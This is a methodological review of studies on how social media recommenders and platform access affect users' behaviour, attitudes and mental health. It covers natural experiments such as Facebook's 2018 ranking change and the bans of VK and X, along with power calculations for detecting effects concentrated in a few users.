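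Shaw first estimated how much a share by one political group in one month increased views by each of the other groups the next month, after accounting for the views the article already had. Shaw reports that homophily, the tendency of shares to reach politically similar users, rose by 117%, but gets this figure by reading a change of 1.17 in the logarithm as a percentage, which works only for small changes. If the logarithms are natural, homophily roughly tripled.

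The second result is a rise in what Shaw calls tribalism, which is how much more likely people are to share news that fits their politics than news that doesn't, given that they have seen it. The published coefficients together imply a rise of about two thirds. The calculation accounts for how often each group saw each outlet, so more exposure to politically friendly outlets can't easily explain the rise.

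Shaw doesn't think tastes changed. In Shaw's model, people care how others react to what they share, so they share partisan news more freely when mostly like-minded friends will see it. Shaw says the change "reveals latent political attitudes rather than shifting them". In support, Shaw reports that the news people saw did not become more like-minded at the time, so new exposure probably didn't change their beliefs.

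A better-targeted feed would produce the same pattern. According to internal documents that Germano and colleagues quote, the new ranking predicted which public posts a user might reshare and moved those up. Suppose Facebook shows conservative articles to conservative users 1,000 times. Half of these views go to people who share 2% of what they see, and half to people who share 0.2%, which gives 11 shares. If the new ranking gives the first group 800 of the views, there will be about 16 shares, although nobody has become more willing to share. This is Omar's case (c) again, and researchers can't distinguish it from a change in the users with counts for five large groups. Following the same individuals through the change would help, as would showing them a fixed set of articles before and after.

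Simultaneous events are also a problem in Shaw's data. Facebook introduced another update at the same time, demoting sources that people distrusted in surveys. Shaw argues that this second update mostly affected fringe sites outside the sample. To rule out a wider shift in the news business, Shaw checked visits to the outlets' own websites and Google searches for their names, and neither changed as Facebook shares did. These checks are good evidence that something on Facebook caused the change. The estimates of how homophily affects tribalism are weaker, because Shaw bases them on 18 monthly averages, nine on each side of the update, and attributes the whole change to homophily.

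Publishers reacted too. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience while readers argued with each other about race. If publishers respond by writing more divisive articles, a before-and-after comparison includes their response, but experiments on individual users miss it. This may be partly why, as Shaw notes, Guess and colleagues found in a separate experiment that reshared news on Facebook had no detectable effect on beliefs.

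Without a comparison group, the timing of a change in user behaviour is weak evidence of its cause. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a paper that found a change in engagement with local Republican parties on Facebook in 2018. Kevin Reuning, a co-author, acknowledged that the researchers couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, and Meta called the findings "implausible". *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) studies later changes with a better design, comparing reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which a policy against news shouldn't affect. Even so, a relative fall in reactions could mean that Facebook showed less news or that users had tired of it.

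### Facebook's spread across colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before it opened to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey. The study compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges where access to it had stayed the same.

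Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect grew with longer exposure, for up to two and a half years.

Ordinary difference-in-differences can give the wrong answer when a platform reaches different places at different times and its effect grows. Suppose Facebook makes a college's mental health index 1 point worse in the first term and 3 points worse in every later term. College A gets it in spring and College B in autumn. Between spring and autumn, B's index worsens by 1 point and A's by 2. A researcher who uses A as the comparison group for B gets 1 − 2 = −1 and concludes that Facebook improved mental health. Newer methods avoid this, for instance by comparing each college only with colleges that don't have the platform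 yet. Braghieri and colleagues got similar results with several of these methods. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, which doesn't require parallel trends between colleges.

The study is strong evidence about Facebook as it was then, but almost none about recommenders, since Facebook only introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after most of the expansion. Students mainly looked at each other's profiles, and Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm largely to unfavourable comparisons with their peers. The survey also didn't measure tastes for content.

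### Ukraine's ban on VK and Brazil's ban on X

In May 2017 Ukraine blocked VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network popular in Ukraine. Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, found that activity on VK fell even though the vast majority of users could legally and technically bypass the block. Users with strong political and social ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as those with weak ties. Golovchenko concludes that ease of access mattered more than politics. If a little inconvenience makes people stop using a site, their earlier time on it is a poor measure of how much they liked it.

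Studies of bans can mistake a change in who remains for a change in what people think. Dek, Kononova and Marchenko examined the same ban for a NATO research centre in *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), their analysis of more than 300,000 profiles showed that the number of active users fell to a third and that those who stayed were more interconnected, more radical and more anti-Ukrainian. As with drop-out from an experiment, the remaining group could become more radical without anyone changing their mind, if moderate users were more likely to leave.

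Golovchenko's result complicates this explanation, because if users with ties to Russia cut back as much as everyone else, the mix shouldn't have moved far towards them. The two studies may have measured different things, since a tie to Russia isn't the same as a radical post. Or the people who stayed may have changed, perhaps because fewer opponents were left to argue with them. Comparing the same people's posts before and after the ban would help to show whether they did.

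Ukraine's ban also affected more than one feed. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, lists the social network Odnoklassniki, the email service Mail.ru and the search engine Yandex among the sites blocked at the same time. A study of the ban therefore estimates the effect of losing all of these services together, in a country at war.

Brazil's ban on X was shorter. The Supreme Court ordered it on 30 August 2024, and on 8 October, as Sahmkow (2024) reported, a judge lifted it after X had settled its fines. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) follows politically engaged Brazilian users from June to December 2024, using about 6.7 million tweets and 430,000 shares of political news. The researchers estimated users' ideology from the news they shared. Their model predicts each user's daily number of tweets as

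exp(user's usual level + that day's level + βₜ × right-leaning),

with a separate βₜ for each month except a baseline month. If βₜ were 0.3 in September, right-leaning users would have tweeted e^0.3, or 1.35, times as much as in the baseline month relative to everyone else.

The ban cut posting sharply but not to zero. Conservatives, who opposed the government, were more likely to get round it, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Right-leaning news sites then made up more of what people shared, and the effects lasted after X returned. The paper's term for this is a "sorting ratchet". The study is good evidence that a ban can change the mix of people and news on a platform. It doesn't show that anyone's political tastes changed, because the same mix would result if left-leaning users had posted less or gone elsewhere.

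Many X users moved to other platforms. *A Blue Start* (2025), which describes a dataset from the rival network Bluesky, records a spike in new accounts and follows when the ban began. People who switch platforms still have a feed, so a study of the ban compares X with its rivals as much as with no social media.

Migration can also affect the comparison group. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) studies 239,917 academics outside Brazil for 14 days before Brazil's ban on X and 30 days after it. It groups them by how many Brazilians they followed (none, one to three, or four or more) and tests whether those with Brazilian contacts were more likely to move to another platform. If they were, using Argentine X users as an unaffected comparison group for Brazil would bias the estimate, because some of the Argentine users would have lost contacts or moved too.

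### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also randomise access to a platform by paying some people to deactivate their accounts. Allcott and co-authors did this with Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections and again before the 2020 presidential election. Deactivation reduced political polarization in 2018, but its effects on polarization were close to zero in 2020.

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends, since both groups live through the same election. But Braghieri and colleagues list several ways in which such experiments are weaker than studies of a launch or a ban. Participants know which group they are in, and the payment itself may improve their mood. The experiments the paper reviews lasted only 1 to 12 weeks. The 2018 experiment's main sample also included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to leave it for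 a month, which excludes those who value it most.

A more basic difference between deactivation experiments and bans is that in an experiment the participants' friends stay on the platform. Someone who quits Facebook on their own misses party invitations but still hears news second-hand from people who use the ranked feed. If everyone leaves, the invitations move elsewhere and nobody passes on news from the feed. A ban could therefore have a large effect on a country's politics even if deactivation had no effect on isolated volunteers.

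Combining either design with a ranking experiment would help to isolate the recommender's effect. If switching to a chronological feed and deactivating an account changed an attitude by the same amount, the ranking would probably be responsible. If only deactivation changed it, the cause could be the posts of followed accounts, the adverts, or the time people gained by leaving the platform.

### When people come back

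How people return to a platform after an outage or ban can indicate how much their use depends on habit. People with a lasting taste for the platform should resume their earlier level of use, while people who used it from habit should use it less at first and then climb back to that level. But other causes produce the same patterns.

| Use after access returns | Suggests | Could also mean |
|---|---|---|
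| Returns to the old level at once | Lasting taste | A big news event, or a ban too short to weaken the habit |
| Starts lower and climbs back | Habit faded and formed again | Friends came back gradually, or the recommender had little recent data |
| Stays lower | Use depended on habit | Users prefer the rival platform they found |

An outage of a few hours can't weaken a habit much. In the habit model that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted to screen time, about 30% of a habit survives three weeks without use. If habits fade at a steady rate, about 6% of one would disappear in a day. Facebook's outage in October 2021 lasted about six hours, which would remove between 1% and 2%. TikTok's interruption in the United States in January 2025 lasted less than a day. Brazil's 39-day ban on X would leave about 11% of the habit by the same calculation, so it was long enough to test whether habits change.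 Attitudes such as affective polarization probably change more slowly than habits.

After the ban, Brazilians came back to X in smaller numbers or posted less. *Após queda no volume de postagens*, by the Brazilian communication school FGV Comunicação Rio, counted an average of 616,000 political posts a day in the month before the ban and 482,000 in the month after it, a fall of 22%. The average during the ban was 140,000. Volume later recovered to its old level, as it would if habits had faded and then re-formed. But FGV attributes the recovery to events such as an attack on the Supreme Court and a police operation, and the totals don't show whether old users posted more or new ones arrived. Brazil also held local elections in October, between the two months that FGV compared.

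As in the screen-time experiment, even a clean pattern would be evidence about use, not about tastes for content. *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey about Nepal's TikTok ban, asked about this more directly. Of the users who returned, 17.65% said their reason for using TikTok had changed, often to something new such as watching brand promotions. But this is a change of purpose that people reported from memory, and the survey has no comparison group to show how many would have changed without the ban.

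A platform could learn much more by running a fixed-menu test before a ban and again on the first day after it ends, both in the affected country and in a similar one without a ban. It would also have to follow up with users who didn't return.

National age limits also let researchers study a change in access, though a less abrupt one. Since December 2025 Australia has required large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds before and after the law has the usual problems, because some of the younger group will get round the rule and many will see older friends' feeds. Comparing teenagers just before and just after their 16th birthdays may be more useful, because the date they gain access has nothing to do with their tastes. Researchers could offer the same menu of videos to people who turned 16 three months ago and people who will turn 16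 next month. These groups would be only four months apart in age. If their choices differed much more than those of two groups under 16 who were also four months apart, that would be evidence that access had changed what they wanted to watch.

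## Check whether a small average hides large effects on a few

Field experiments on feeds have mostly found average effects of a few hundredths of an SD, or none. Suppose a feed widens the average gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 0.03 SD, which is about 1 point if the SD is 35 points. The feed may have widened everyone's gap by about 1 point, which hardly anyone would notice. It may instead have widened the gap by a full SD, or 35 points, for 3% of users and left everyone else unchanged. On a platform with 100 million users, that 3% would be 3 million people.

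The difference between these cases is in how far apart users end up, which researchers measure with the variance (the SD squared). Moving everyone equally leaves the variance unchanged. If a share p of users moves by d SDs and the rest stay put, it rises from 1 to

1 + p(1 − p)d²,

provided that the people who move started out like everyone else. For 3% of users and a full SD, this gives 1.029, a rise of about 3%.

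A rise that small is hard to detect. For a bell-shaped outcome and n users per group, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' variances has a standard error of 2/√n. An 80% chance of a significant result again requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so

n ≈ (5.6 / 0.0287)² ≈ 38,000 users per group.

Detecting the average itself takes only 17,400. Other patterns with the same average are easier or harder to find.

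| How users respond | Average effect | Rise in variance | Users per group to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD | None | No number is enough |
| 30% move 0.1 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.2% | 7.1 million |
| 3% move 1 SD | 0.03 SD | 2.9% | 38,000 |
| 1% move 3 SD | 0.03 SD | 8.9% | 5,000 |
| 16.5% move up 1 SD, 13.5% move down 1 SD | 0.03 SD | 30% | 460 |

### Methods for finding uneven effects

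A variance test compares the spread of outcomes in the two groups. It requires no theory about who is susceptible, and with a good baseline survey it needs far fewer users. If the first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, the same 3% of users add about 8% to the variance that the baseline doesn't predict, and 5,200 users per group are enough to detect the increase. Stray and colleagues got 3,739 responses to their last survey across all six groups, so even their experiment was too small for this test.

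The test can miss a real effect or find a false one. If the 3% started half an SD below average, moving them up one SD would leave the variance almost unchanged. If they started one SD above average, the same shift would raise it by 9%. A feed that only made people answer more carelessly would also raise the variance. For outcomes such as minutes of far-right video, where most people have zero and a few have thousands, the variance depends on a handful of users, so the test needs many times more people.

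Counting the people whose answers changed a lot doesn't work well either. If people's before and after answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 6% of the control group will appear to rise by a full SD from noise alone. If the feed really moved 3% of the treatment group that far, about 7% of that group would appear to rise by a full SD. A large enough study could detect the difference between the two shares, but it couldn't identify which people the feed had moved.

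Quantile comparisons compare particular points in the distribution, such as the median or the 95th percentile. If everyone moves 0.03 SD, every percentile moves 0.03 SD. If 3% of users move a full SD, the median rises by 0.026 SD, the 95th percentile by 0.06 and the 99th by 0.09. This pattern would suggest that the effect is uneven, but high percentiles are hard to estimate precisely, and the uncertainty at the 95th is about twice that of the average. The comparison also describes groups rather than individuals, since the person at the 95th percentile after one feed might not have been there after another.

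A preregistered subgroup analysis is the most powerful tool when researchers have a good idea of who is susceptible. Suppose the 3% all belong to a group that makes up 10% of users, such as unusually lonely people. The average effect within that group is then 0.3 SD, and about 200 lonely users in each arm would be enough to detect it.

In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, turning the algorithm on shifted opinions by 0.12 SD among the 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed. If it had no effect on the others, pooling everyone would have given an average effect of about 0.03 SD (0.24 × 0.12). The researchers could see the larger effect because they had asked people which feed they used before assigning them to one.

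When there are many possible subgroups, researchers can search them with a causal forest. The algorithm builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits users by recorded characteristics, such as age or time spent on the app, to find groups whose treatment effects differ most. To reduce the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern, each tree uses some users to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects, and the algorithm averages over the trees to predict an effect for each kind of user. If nothing in the records distinguishes the susceptible 3%, the forest will predict 0.03 SD for everyone. Gauthier and colleagues used a related method, but only to choose which characteristics to adjust for.

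### Why subgroup findings often fail to replicate

If researchers split users in two on each of ten recorded characteristics, they get twenty subgroups, and on average one will show a significant effect by chance even if the feed affects nobody. Even if researchers test only one subgroup, a significant finding will often fail to replicate because subgroups are small. In a study with 17,400 users per group, a subgroup containing 10% of users has 1,740 per group. The standard error of its estimated effect is 0.034 SD, so a positive estimate must exceed 0.066 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.03 SD, every positive significant estimate is more than twice too large, and an identical second study has about a 14% chance of reaching significance again.

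Researchers also tend to conclude that an effect differs between men and women when it is significant for men but not for women. To show a difference, they have to compare the two effects directly. With equal numbers of men and women, the estimated difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.03 SD therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.03 SD, or about 70,000 per group.

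A true finding can also fail to recur because the next study recruits different people, the platform has changed its ranking, or an election has ended. A causal forest doesn't remove these problems, so its findings need to be tested on new users, with the subgroup fixed beforehand.

### The case that harm falls on a few

Most people see very little extreme content. Chen and colleagues found that between July and December 2020, only 6% of their 1,181 participants watched any video from an extremist YouTube channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. For "alternative" channels, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time. That 1.7% watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week, compared with 12 minutes for all participants.

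The heavy viewers were mostly people who already held hostile views. The researchers' model uses attitudes measured in 2018 to predict that someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest score would watch for 383 minutes. The model assumes that each extra point on the five-point scale multiplies viewing by the same factor of about 5.6, so the top figure may depend heavily on a few people. The figure for extremist videos certainly depends heavily on a few people, since 0.6% of the sample is roughly seven people, before allowing for survey weights.

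In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review similar evidence from several platforms and conclude that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a "narrow fringe" of people who are motivated to look for it. Around the 2016 US election, for example, 1% of Twitter users received 80% of the exposures to links from dubious websites. They argue that platforms and researchers should measure this fringe separately because the risk of harm is greatest there. They add that changes in attitudes tend to fade quickly, so they are more likely to build up in people who see such content often.

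The review attributes 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels to 6.3% of YouTube users and cites Chen and colleagues, but their paper gives 0.6% of participants for 80% of viewing time and 1.1% for 80% of views. The 6.3% figure may come from another version of the paper. Three of the five reviewers had co-written studies of YouTube that the review relies on. A commentary in the same issue of *Nature* interprets the wider evidence differently. Scientific American reports that it calls online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

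Both papers are about who sees extreme content. To find out who changes, researchers can measure the same person many times.

### One person measured many times

*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* argues that a small average effect may hide individual effects that range from very positive to very negative. To estimate these individual effects, researchers in the Netherlands sent adolescents six short surveys a day for three weeks. Each survey asked how long they had used Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour and how they felt at that moment. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each adolescent's feelings changed when their use rose above their own average.

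*Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (Valkenburg and colleagues, 2021) found no effect or a very small one (between −0.10 and 0.10 on a standardised scale) for 88% of adolescents, a positive effect for 4% and a negative effect for 8%. *Person-Specific Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues) reports effects on well-being ranging from −0.30 to 0.35. If the same adolescents remained in the 8% over time, schools or parents could direct help to them.

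In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual responses to social media last by repeating the three weeks of surveys with 297 adolescents six months later. The adolescents' average levels of well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.73 between the two periods. Their individual responses to social media were much less stable, with correlations of 0.25 for self-esteem, 0.11 for well-being and 0.05 for closeness to friends. Social media had a negative effect on well-being both times for only 3% of adolescents, and on self-esteem for 9%, using a lower cut-off of 0.05.

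Some of this instability is probably noise. Adolescents completed about 97 surveys in the first period and 73 in the second. An estimate for one adolescent from 97 answers has a standard error of about 0.10 before the model's adjustments, which is as large as the effects being classified, so even perfectly stable effects would have produced correlations well below 1. Some of the change was probably real, because a Covid lockdown came between the two periods and the average effect on closeness to friends rose from −0.02 to 0.09. Either way, three weeks of surveys can't reliably identify the adolescents whom social media will harm six months later.

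Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) argue in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* that this method, which describes variation around the average, yields less informative findings than it could. Vuorre et al. (2025) write that the associations in this literature "have little bearing on causality". Adolescents choose when to pick up their phones, so if a lonely boy opens Instagram because he feels bad, the model may count his mood as an effect of Instagram. Random assignment within one person would fix this. For example, an app could switch Ines between two feeds on randomly chosen days and compare her mood after each.

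Switching one person between two feeds on different days can measure how the feeds affect that person if the effects disappear overnight. A preference change caused by a feed would carry over from one day to the next, so the person's choices on days with one feed would also reflect the other. Testing whether a feed changes tastes for months requires different people in each group, so the effect on any one person can't be calculated.

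### Heavy viewers may not be the people who changed

Viewing would be concentrated among a few users even if no recommender had ever influenced anyone. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users each watch one extreme video a year, and the other 10, who have always liked such videos, each watch 400. Those 10 account for 80% of the views. The viewing data would look the same if the recommender had given them that taste several years earlier.

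The people a feed changes most may not be its heaviest users. Someone who already rates the other party at 0 can't rate it any lower, and someone who watches extreme videos for six hours a week has little room to watch more. A feed could cause a larger change in someone who goes from watching no such videos to one a day, even if that person still watches far less than the top 1%. A study that looks for effects only among heavy viewers would miss this change.

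It is too easy to dismiss any null result by saying that the average hides harm to a few people. Researchers who believe this should say before the experiment who those people are, what will change and by how much. For example, they could predict that lonely users who joined in the past month will pick extreme videos from a fixed menu 0.3 SD more often after eight weeks of the recommender than after eight weeks of a chronological feed. A well-powered study that found no such effect would then be evidence against their claim.

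A null average still limits how many users can have been strongly affected. If a confidence interval excludes effects above 0.02 SD, no more than 2% of users can have moved up a full SD, unless others moved down. This exception matters for polarization, because a feed could plausibly make some people more hostile and others less so. But large effects in both directions would greatly raise the variance, as in the last row of the table, so a study with a few hundred users per group could detect them.

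### People the studies miss

Everything so far assumes that susceptible people take part. Chen and colleagues invited 1,000 people who had expressed high levels of resentment in 2018, and 97 installed the browser extension, whereas 778 of the 2,000 people in their national sample did. The people the researchers most wanted to observe were about a quarter as likely to join. Even after weighting, 19% of those who installed the extension had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33% of everyone surveyed.

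If a feed shifts the preferences of 3% of users by a full standard deviation (SD) and leaves the rest unchanged, the average effect is 0.03 SD. If those 3% are a quarter as likely as other users to volunteer for a study, they make up only 0.8% of the sample, and the average effect in the sample falls to 0.008 SD. Detecting an effect that small takes about 270,000 users per group. Survey weights can correct for the underrepresentation only if researchers know what distinguishes these people and recruit enough of them.

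Susceptible people can also drop out later in a study. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last. If susceptible people quit at the same rate in every group, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it provides little information about them.

Browser extensions also miss phone use, so someone who scrolls for hours on a phone may appear in the data as a light user. The altered feed barely reaches such people, who may be the most susceptible.

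Most feed experiments, including the one by Stray and colleagues, recruit only adults, so their results don't show how a feed affects a 14-year-old. The Dutch project did study adolescents, but in a single school. The researchers invited 745 students, got parental consent for 400 and had complete data from 297. Parents who worry about their child's phone use might be more likely to consent, or less. Few studies cover people outside the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more false and extremist content outside these regions, partly because platforms moderate less. Facebook spent 3.2 million hours working on misleading content in 2020, but only 13% of that time went to content outside the United States.

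### Oversampling, very large samples and new users

| Approach | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversample people likely to be susceptible | 30% of the chosen group moving a full SD, with about 200 people per arm | Finds nothing if the guess is wrong or the people refuse |
| Recruit a very large sample | 3% of all users moving a full SD, with 38,000 per arm, or 0.6% with a million | Doesn't reveal who moved |
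| Follow people from the day they join | Effects on people whom this recommender hasn't yet influenced | Many leave early, and some bring tastes from other platforms |

Oversampling is the cheapest option in theory, but recruitment can use up the savings. If an experiment needs 400 people from a group that makes up 10% of users, and one in ten accepts, as in Chen and colleagues' resentful group, the researchers have to survey 40,000 people to find 4,000 to invite. Chen and colleagues avoided this screening because their survey company already had the 2018 answers. The audit that copied real viewing histories onto bots also included nearly all of its heaviest far-right viewers without anyone having to agree to anything new, but a bot can't show whether a person changes.

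Only platforms can run studies with very large samples, and they could measure tastes without a survey by including a short, fixed menu of items in the app. Users wouldn't have to volunteer, so the sample would include resentful users, teenagers and people on phones. Because they hadn't volunteered, the platform would need strong ethical oversight before testing anything that might harm a few of them.

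Neither approach helps if the recommender changed users' preferences years ago, because an experiment on existing users would then find little, however many it included. A platform could avoid this by randomly assigning new users to feeds at sign-up and offering them all the same menu on the first day and again after eight weeks. The first menu would also record the tastes people brought with them, so the platform could test on a later group of new users whether people with the tastes it had linked to larger effects really were more susceptible.

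Today's newcomers differ from the people who joined in 2015, and most adults have already used another recommender. The youngest users come closest to having no history, but they are also the hardest for outside researchers to recruit. If many newcomers leave within the first month, the platform has to contact them for the second menu too, since a person who quit because the feed upset her may be one of the few it changed most.
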